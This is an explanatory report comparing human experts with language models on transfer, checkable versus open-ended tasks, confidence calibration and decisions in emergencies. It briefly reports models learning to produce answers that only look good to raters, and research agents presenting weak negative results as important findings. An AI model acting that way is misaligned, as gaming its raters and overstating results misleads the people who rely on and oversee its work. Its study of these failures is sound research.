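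Either condition can fail without the other. If the price of a share is close to unpredictable in the short run, quick and accurate feedback won't teach anyone to predict it. In other work the cues exist, but the feedback is late, missing or misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow an extreme example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. A physician in the early twentieth century seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined their tongues by hand without washing between patients and so infected them, which made every case appear to confirm the physician's skill.

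James Shanteau had found a similar pattern when he reviewed studies of expert judgement in *Competence in Experts* (1992). The experts who performed well included weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. Those who performed poorly included psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. The stronger group tended to judge things rather than people's behaviour, to meet similar problems repeatedly and to receive feedback.

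Since these features usually occur together, Shanteau's lists can't show how much feedback matters by itself. Better feedback might improve parole decisions, or human behaviour might be too hard to predict for feedback to help. The lists also divide people by occupation, which is too coarse. Physicians, nurses and auditors appear on both, and Kahneman and Klein point out that the same professional can have expertise in some parts of a job and none in others.

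### What this predicts for AI

After training language models on text, developers train them further with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. Training makes the steps that led to success more likely. This training meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well, because the rules of arithmetic don't change and the feedback is fast and nearly always correct.

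No program can check whether a research question is worth a year's work. Developers can have people or other models rate the answers, but these ratings are slower or less reliable than automatic checks, and a model may learn to produce answers that only look good to the rater. Any skill at tasks like this has to come from imperfect feedback, from the original training on text, or from transfer from checkable tasks. If transfer is as limited in models as it is in people, models should be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and the gap should widen as developers do more training on checkable ones.

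Some transfer between subjects does occur. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models that had extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little elsewhere. The models differed in many ways, so the team also trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. It often lost other abilities when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but its gains carried over well to other subjects when it learned by reinforcement learning.

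That is better than the human record on far transfer, though newer models have superseded Qwen3-14B. Several of the other tests, such as coding and science questions, also had checkable answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence of transfer between subjects than of transfer to tasks with no agreed answer.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested models on both kinds of task in November 2026. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

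The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The comparison with people matters because hours of programming and the quality of an argument have no common unit. Doing better than people on one kind of task and worse on the other is stronger evidence of a gap than two unrelated scores.

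So far models have been weaker at hard-to-score tasks, as predicted, but Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on them. A result like "none were useful" can also miss progress, because the designs could improve a great deal before any of them became useful.

Results are similar when models judge other people's research ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These scores show no improvement on this test, although models advanced quickly in other areas during those months. They don't show that newer models are worse, because a model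 that guessed could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60% on 92 pairs.

### Six days to write a research paper

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also worked on the experiment it cites, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

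Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two AI papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credits and full web access, but it couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
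|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The authors rejected both papers. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings.

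The agents had to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Grok-4.20 had a similar difficulty with the altered computer tasks.

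The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, and no human researcher attempted the same task in that time. Lack of time only partly explains the failures, because both agents finished early and used less than half of their model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures occurred.

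Newer models have since superseded both, and two papers are a very small sample. The experiment also took place at one point in time, so it can show a gap but not whether the gap is growing. Researchers would have to repeat it with newer models to find out, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

### Is checkability the real dividing line?

Open-ended tasks are also often longer and less clearly defined than checkable ones, and they are less like what the models practised. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Those problems also have checkable answers, but Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the test's setup. The test also had little data from before reasoning models,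 so the analysis could have missed a change. If the lack of focused training does explain the result, practice matters as much as whether a program could check the answer.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This division of labour fits the prediction, but it could also reflect a decision to keep people in charge.

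According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Programmers can usually test whether such code works, so a task can be very hard for an agent even when its result can be checked.

Benchmarks can also overstate how well AI models do ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures for the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain, partly because the comparison relies on converting one benchmark's scores into another's. We also can't tell from the ratios how much of the gap comes from a lack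 of checkable answers, because research inside a company also involves shared code, unstated aims and other people's decisions.

A better test would keep the task the same and change only the feedback. For example, one group of agents could work on a research question with a program that scores each attempt, while another group works on the same question but judges its own attempts. If the second group did much worse, the missing feedback would be the cause. This would measure how much agents depend on feedback while they work. To learn what feedback during training contributes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

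### What is a different field for a language model?

A language model's training data includes text about both military campaigns and radiation treatment. It probably also includes Gick and Holyoak's experiment, which textbooks often describe, so a correct answer to the tumour problem would be little evidence of transfer. On Barnett and Ceci's first scale, the field of knowledge, a model trained on nearly all written subjects rarely faces a task far from its training data.

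But people can fail to use knowledge they have. Gick and Holyoak's students had memorised the fortress story minutes earlier, and most still didn't connect it to the tumour problem. A model that has learned the relevant facts in two fields could likewise fail to connect them. Testing this would require giving a model an unpublished pair of problems from different fields, with and without a hint that the first might help with the second.

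On the other scales, a task can be far from anything a model has practised. The research agents were working in a familiar field, on a computer, in a programming language they knew well, but the form of the work was unfamiliar. The project lasted several days, and they had to decide how to use their time and when the result was good enough. Most of their failures came from the form of the work, and far fewer came from not knowing the subject. Far transfer usually means a new subject for people, but for these agents it seems to have meant a new kind of task in a subject they knew.

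Researchers also disagree about how much transfer expertise needs. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means solving many problems with a few general ideas, as when physicists use the same inverse square law for gravity and electric charge. Kilov replies that human experts mostly rely on a large store of specific patterns and look flexible because they have seen so many cases. On this view, a general AI system could be an "archipelago of experts", a collection of separate skills with few connections between them.

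Kilov's account fits the results on specialists better than the idea of a few general principles does, although Kilov accepts that scientists sometimes make real leaps between fields. The account may also explain why breadth helps models so much. The more cases a model has learned from, the more often a new task will resemble one of them, and the less often the model will need far transfer. Reading more about research is less likely to help with choosing a research question, because published papers mostly show choices that worked and include few of the abandoned projects that would show what a bad choice looks like.

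## Confidence when the case is unfamiliar

Gick and Holyoak's students often failed to notice that something they knew applied to a new problem. The opposite mistake is failing to notice that familiar knowledge no longer applies. People who make this mistake carry on as usual because they see no reason to ask for help, slow down or decline the case.

### The cost of an unnoticed drop

Suppose a physician diagnoses 80 of 100 familiar cases correctly and is 80% confident in each diagnosis, and so is perfectly calibrated. On 100 unfamiliar cases, the physician gets only 50 right but is still 80% confident, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points. A second physician also gets 50 of the unfamiliar cases right but is only 50% confident, and so is still calibrated.

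The two are equally good at diagnosing the unfamiliar cases. But suppose both consult a specialist whenever their confidence is below 70%, and the specialist corrects four out of five errors. The first physician never asks, so all 50 errors remain, while the second always asks, which leaves only ten. The second might also order another test or try a different method. A physician or AI system that doesn't notice a problem has no reason to take any of these steps, though noticing isn't always enough. Grok-4.20 recognised changes to its computer but didn't find the cause.

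Researchers often measure confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong answer scores 0.8² = 0.64. The first physician scores 0.16 on the familiar cases and 0.34 on the unfamiliar ones. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25 on either set.

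Confidence can also be useful for ranking answers even when the percentages are wrong. If a physician is right 60% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, and 30% of the time when claiming 70%, both confidence levels are far too high. But the diagnoses made with 70% confidence are still the ones that most need a second look.

### Physicians and hard cases

In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the results of definitive tests, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at each stage. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was nearly as high on the harder cases (6.4) as on the easier ones (7.2).

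A rating of 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean a 64% chance of being right, so the exact amount of overconfidence is uncertain, but confidence clearly fell far less than accuracy. Confidence also seemed to affect what the physicians did, since more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. They did ask for more reference materials on harder cases, but *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, notes that they mostly didn't seek more tests or consultations.

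People can also misjudge which cases are harder. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports results for seven cases. In the hardest case, 34.9% of participants were right, and average confidence was 6.33 out of 10. In another, 53.6% were right, but average confidence was lower, at 6.06. Because the participants included students, these figures don't show how well experienced dentists judge their own accuracy.

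Physicians may sense that a case is difficult without acting on it. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which medical residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than the ones they got right, and put more effort into them. But they wanted to consult additional resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small real difference is possible, but most of their requests can't have come from recognising an error.

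These studies compare easier and harder cases, which isn't quite the same as familiar and unfamiliar ones. A common disease can be hard to diagnose, and a rare one can be easy if it has an unmistakable sign.

### What chess experts expected of other players

In the smothered-mate experiment, Bilalić and colleagues also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to predict how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

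| Level | Predicted to find the shorter mate | Found it |
|---|---|---|
| International master | 86% | 50% |
| Master | 74% | 18% |
| Candidate master | 59% | 0% |

The experts ranked the three levels correctly but greatly underestimated fixation. One commented that "No Master would miss" the shorter solution in this position. The experts already knew the answer, which probably made it look easier to find. Because they were judging other players, the result doesn't measure confidence in their own play, but it suggests that experts are poor at anticipating where a familiar idea will mislead their colleagues.

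The players who missed the shorter mate had no obvious reason to doubt their solution either, because the smothered mate does win. As Bilalić and colleagues point out, nothing in the position shows that the familiar solution is inferior. A player could make the same mistake in many games without finding out.

### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) describes American programmes in which forecasters gave reliable probabilities for rain and for daily maximum and minimum temperatures. For rain, "reliable" means that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance.

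Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, while a physician may never hear that another hospital changed a diagnosis. Forecasters also state their confidence as a number every day, so they get feedback on their confidence as well as their predictions. Prompt feedback probably explains much of their success, though this comparison, like Shanteau's lists, can't isolate its effect. Good calibration in ordinary weather also doesn't show that forecasters would stay calibrated in a kind of storm they had never seen.

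### Do language models lower their confidence on harder questions?

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

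Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the type of question by asking the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated how likely their prediction was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables gave the actual probabilities. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

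Models varied widely around these averages. If a model's confidence never changed, its overconfidence would rise by about one point for each point of added difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The figure was 0.189 for o3 and 0.092 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which reason at length before answering. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

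This test of self-knowledge is easy in one respect, because people can tell from the question how difficult it is. Guessing an age of death to within a year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20 years. When a malaria case looks like flu, the doctor has no similar sign that the diagnosis is difficult.

Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence, in both people and models, is a noisy signal of accuracy that only partly adjusts to the difficulty of a question. This would produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even if nobody had an inflated opinion of their ability. The physicians' results would then be weaker evidence of arrogance, though the risk to their patients would be the same.

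Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. The one human tester had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105, with only 70.5% of answers correct. One person can't represent people in general, but the result shows that someone can answer fewer questions correctly than the most accurate model and still judge their own answers about as well as the best-calibrated one.

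### Predicting success on unsolved problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are less familiar to a model because there is no published solution for it to remember. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then tried to settle them over about three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated.

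| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87 problems, but it solved nine. Solving nine was impressive mathematics, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have gotten by saying 50% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and mistook that for a full proof.

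The model chose the problems that looked most solvable, which probably exaggerates the gap. Anyone who chooses this way will include some problems that are harder than they thought and leave out those that are easier than they thought. The experiment therefore can't show how well calibrated the model would be on problems someone else chose.

Its confidence was still useful for ranking problems. Between a problem it solved and one it didn't, it had given the solved problem the higher chance of success about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 71% is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. A mathematician with limited computing time could sensibly start with the problems it rated highest, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may judge their chances differently.

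A change in working conditions can also leave confidence misleadingly high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models the same financial questions twice, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents hidden among many others. Accuracy fell by 4 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 18 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Sánchez found that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a reader would have no way to tell which answers to check. The automatic grader affected some of the study's conclusions, so the exact drops are uncertain.

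### Knowing when not to answer

A person or model that can't give a reliable probability might still be able to judge when to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with difficult factual questions. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when *p* is above one half.

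In the results available at the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. This implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, although its published scores imply that it answered only about 59% correctly. It gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was just 4%. (Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 later that month.)

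Models have improved considerably at this. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the original test, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The newer version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the change in questions can't explain the improvement. But models that know more don't always get better at declining to answer. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on this test, but among the questions it didn't get right, the share it answered wrongly rather than declining rose by 14 points to 50%.

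Events after a model's training present a different problem, because the model may treat outdated information as current. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions based on web pages that appeared after the models' training data ended. The models denied something the question took for granted in 32.4% of responses without search results and 13.8% with them. A model that denies a recent event has detected a conflict with what it learned in training, but has treated the question as wrong.

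### How training affects confidence

Reinforcement learning for checkable tasks usually rewards a right answer and gives no reward for a wrong one. If declining also gets no reward, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining. This training could therefore make a model more accurate while teaching it to answer when it should decline.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions with no definite answer, such as mathematics problems with essential information removed. To study the effect of reasoning training, it compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. They sometimes expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway.

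Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the same model after successive stages of training. Overall, training made it better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made it worse. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to decline less often. All these models are now old, and the recent AA-Omniscience results show that strong models don't have to behave this way.

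The confidence that models state can also be far too high. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a small model that answered 13.8% of mathematics questions correctly but was overconfident by about 77 points, which implies an average confidence of roughly 91%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy also left models severely overconfident. But training can target the problem directly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with only 3 billion adjustable numbers, trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing, matched or beat much larger models that lacked this training.

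Models sometimes contain better information about their accuracy than their answers show. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right, then adjusts its stated confidence to match. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, even when they answered the unsolvable ones. Similarly, the medical residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex but were not clearly more likely to want help with them.

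Such methods are less certain to keep working on unfamiliar material. In *CALIBER*, a 2026 study of confidence before and after reasoning, researchers trained models to judge their confidence on mathematics problems. On two sets of science and trivia questions, these models were also better calibrated than models trained by the best comparable method, though their calibration remained imperfect. But *Confidence Before Answering* found that separate programs trained to predict a model's accuracy often lost their advantage when the questions changed to programming or factual recall. These programs also rely on learned heuristics, so a distribution shift can make them err along with the model they are supposed to check.

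For now, the safest prediction is that stated confidence will fall less than accuracy as cases become harder or less familiar, unless feedback or training has specifically improved calibration. This prediction is only about confidence, because a person or AI system can be well calibrated and still be wrong most of the time.

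## Crises and accidents outside the laboratory

A confident mistake that loses someone a few points in an experiment can kill people in a burning building or an aircraft. Researchers can't create real danger to see how experts respond, so they interview people who have been through emergencies or study accident investigations. This evidence comes from the situations that matter most, but it usually lacks the control groups and matched versions that made the earlier experiments informative.

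### How fire commanders decide

Standard theories of decision-making describe a person who lists several options, scores each one and picks the best. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked whether experts do this when they have less than a minute to decide. They interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. The officers described each incident from start to finish, then went through it again with the interviewers, who found a total of 156 points where an officer could have acted differently.

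In Klein and colleagues' study, officers compared options in only 18 of the 156 decisions. In 127, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that usually goes with it, without considering another. The researchers had expected officers to compare just two options at a time, and had thought this was a radical idea.

The researchers called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander first matches the scene to a familiar type, using cues such as the colour of the smoke. This brings to mind what to aim for, what should happen next and a short list of possible actions, with the most typical one first. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action at this scene. The commander orders the action if it seems to work, adjusts it if it almost works, and rejects it and imagines the next one if it fails.

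One commander went through these steps in less than a minute when deciding how to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. But she was face down, and he realised that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind, and ordered one.

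The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used an ordinary rope. He had adapted well by using a familiar tool in a new way, but he had stopped at the first idea that seemed good enough, much like the chess players who settled for the smothered mate.

The model may also explain how experts notice that they have misread a situation. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. The officer didn't know what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think the officer was reacting to a combination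 of heat, quiet and ineffective water that didn't fit any familiar type of fire. The officer could act without a diagnosis because leaving was the safe choice whatever the cause, just as lowering the nose is the right response to any stall.

### When nothing looks familiar

One fire was unlike anything the officers had seen. In the middle of winter, a huge tank ruptured at an oil and gas pumping station, and the burning oil made a wall of flames over 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam.

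| How officers decided | Pumping station (22 decisions) | All other incidents (134 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |

According to Klein and colleagues, the fire reduced experienced chiefs "to the level of novices". They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day planning. The fire lasted a week, and the chiefs got it under control largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of this size and could immediately see what to do.

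This fits the research on specialists outside their specialty, but the table doesn't prove that unfamiliarity made the chiefs deliberate. They may have deliberated because several fire departments had to agree on each step, and groups have to discuss their options even when each member has a favourite.

### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews can reveal cues that are hard to put in a manual, such as how spongy a roof feels with a fire beneath it, but they are weaker evidence of how people decide. The officers were speaking from memory, and 13 of the incidents had happened more than a year earlier. Someone who rejected an option in two seconds may not remember it. When officers couldn't think of any alternatives, the interviewers sometimes suggested some, so the count of 156 decisions depends partly on the interviewers. Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether two people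 would classify a decision the same way, and they presented the model as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

These interviews also covered how officers decided, not whether the decisions were right, so they can't show how often quick recognition was wrong.

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) reduced their reliance on memory by filming real incidents in Britain from the commander's point of view. They coded the footage independently and used it to prompt the commanders' recollections. The commanders' decision-making differed markedly from the models behind their official guidance. This supports Klein's claim that experts in emergencies don't decide in the textbook way, but it lends weaker support to his account of how they do decide.

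Experienced commanders don't always become more flexible when the situation calls for it. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, put 43 British commanders through two simulated emergencies. In one, children had fallen down a remote sinkhole, and official guidance allowed commanders to depart from standard procedure to save lives. The other was a contained fire in a flat, where the guidance gave no reason to do so. Only ten commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, compared with 23 at the fire.

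Butler and colleagues had predicted this, because laboratory studies suggest that stress makes people rely more on rules and habits, and the sinkhole was the more stressful incident. Another explanation is that the two departures carried different risks. The one at the sinkhole could mean lowering a firefighter with equipment that couldn't bring them back up, while the one at the fire meant sending in one crew without a second to protect it, a shortcut that may seem safe to someone who has handled many such fires.

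### The stall near Buffalo

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed at night while approaching Buffalo, New York. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board's report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), describes how the crew's response to a manageable problem caused a stall.

The crew had set a switch for icy conditions, which raised the speed that triggers the stall warning by about 15 knots. But they had chosen landing speeds for an aircraft without ice. For 18 seconds, their displays showed the airspeed falling towards the warning speed, and neither pilot reacted. Then the control column began to shake and the autopilot disconnected.

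The aircraft was still more than 20 knots above its normal stall speed, and recovering would not have taken exceptional skill. But the captain pulled back on the control column with a force of 37 pounds, which raised the nose and caused the stall that the warning should have helped him avoid. A safety device then pushed the column forward three times to lower the nose, and he pulled against it each time, with 41, 90 and finally 160 pounds.

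Many people blame the captain's training. Like other airlines, Colgan taught pilots to respond to a stall warning by adding power and staying within 100 feet of their altitude. Some examiners failed anyone who didn't. This works before a stall, when the engines can restore the lost speed, but a pilot who has already stalled has to give up altitude. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, the former NTSB investigator Roger Cox argues that the captain's pulling back was consistent with having been taught to keep the plane level.

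Cox also describes a 1996 crash that makes a stronger case against such training. The crew of a DC-8 stalled it on purpose during a test flight, so the stall itself can't have surprised them. A senior manager had insisted that pilots recover by using power instead of lowering the nose. The crew kept the nose high and crashed, although Cox was sure that the pilot in command, who had a background like his own, understood the proper recovery.

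But the Colgan captain didn't do as he had been trained. The procedure called for full power, and Colgan pilots told investigators that this usually required some forward pressure on the column. The captain pulled back before adding power, and never added full power. The pull may have been a more basic reaction. Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, calls continuing to pull "the natural reaction of flight crews" in Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010). An NTSB presentation describes the captain's actions as consistent with startle and confusion.

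A month later, another Colgan crew got the same early warning while approaching Burlington, Vermont, also with the switch in the wrong position for their chosen speed. That captain lowered the nose and added power, and the warning stopped in less than five seconds. So the airline's training didn't make pulling back inevitable. But the comparison is imperfect, because she was already flying by hand and didn't have to take over suddenly from the autopilot, and a crash had killed another of the airline's crews only weeks before.

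Training better explains why the first captain was unprepared than why he pulled back on the controls. The NTSB points out that Colgan's pilots knew when each practice stall was coming, flew it by hand and never practised with the icing switch on. Casner's pilots also struggled with emergencies that differed from the ones they had practised. Training may also be part of why the captain then resisted the safety device. An examiner who demonstrated the device in a simulator said that most pilots also tried to override it.

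The official causes don't settle what role stall training played. According to Plane & Pilot, the NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause and listed four contributing factors, including the crew's failure to monitor airspeed and the airline's procedures for choosing it. The board did not list stall training as a factor, though it criticized the training elsewhere.

It is also doubtful that this was a failure of expertise. The captain had failed three official flight tests at the first attempt and had struggled with a stall exercise at an earlier training school. He was qualified, but there is little sign that he performed better than other pilots in ordinary conditions.

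### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

The Colgan captain needed only a standard response, but in other emergencies people have survived by inventing a new one. On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote areas) landed near a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, where a local fire guard joined them. They expected to have the fire under control by the next morning, but it crossed the gulch below them, cut them off from the river and came up the slope behind them.

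They hurried uphill through dry grass. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their heavy tools, and then realised that they couldn't outrun the fire. He lit the grass in front of him, stepped into the burned patch, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn, and called to the others to join him, but no one did. Dodge survived by lying in the ashes, two others escaped through a gap in the rocks at the top of the slope, and the other 13 died.

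The crew had not been trained to light escape fires. The two surviving runners later recalled being baffled that their foreman started another fire in front of them. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that the crew had lost their understanding of the situation and their structure as a team. In his account, once they had dropped their tools, they were no longer a crew fighting a fire, and Dodge's order made no sense to them.

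In the terms used for the pilots, Dodge had found a new frame but couldn't pass it on in the few moments he had. This reading is plausible, but no one can know what the men who died were thinking. Some may not have heard him over the fire, and others may have understood the idea but thought running was safer. Weick also relied heavily on *Young Men and Fire*, a book Norman Maclean wrote decades after the event.

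### Steering with the engines on United 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago, broke apart. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The designers had considered losing all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it, and the airline's maintenance experts couldn't offer one over the radio.

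The pilots found that they could still steer a little by changing the power of the two remaining engines. More power on the left turned the aircraft right, and more power on both tended to raise the nose. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles while Captain Al Haynes and the others handled the radio, the landing gear and the remaining decisions. About 44 minutes after the failure, they reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing and 112 people died, but 184 survived.

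In its 1990 report, the NTSB praised the crew for doing far better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Its investigators had other DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator, and concluded that it was practically impossible to control speed, direction and rate of descent together well enough to land safely. Few accidents offer even this limited comparison with other pilots, and it makes the crew's achievement harder to dismiss as luck.

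### What separated success from failure?

The United crew had about 45 minutes, while Dodge's crew had moments and the Colgan captain had seconds. The United crew could make a small change in power, see how the aircraft responded and try again, and they had an extra expert to share the work. Dodge's crew at Mann Gulch could not test his idea on a small scale and had to accept it at once or not at all.

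The failures also differed in how obvious they were. The United pilots could hardly carry on as usual, because the aircraft didn't respond when they moved their controls. The Colgan captain's controls still worked, and pulling back raised the nose, at least at first. Dodge's crew were running away from a fire, which normally makes sense. An old frame may be easier to abandon when it stops working completely than when it still seems to help.

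These are reasonable explanations, but three events are too few to test them. Time, teamwork and feedback all favoured the United crew, so we can't tell which mattered most. The events also required different responses, a standard one for Colgan and new ones for the other two.

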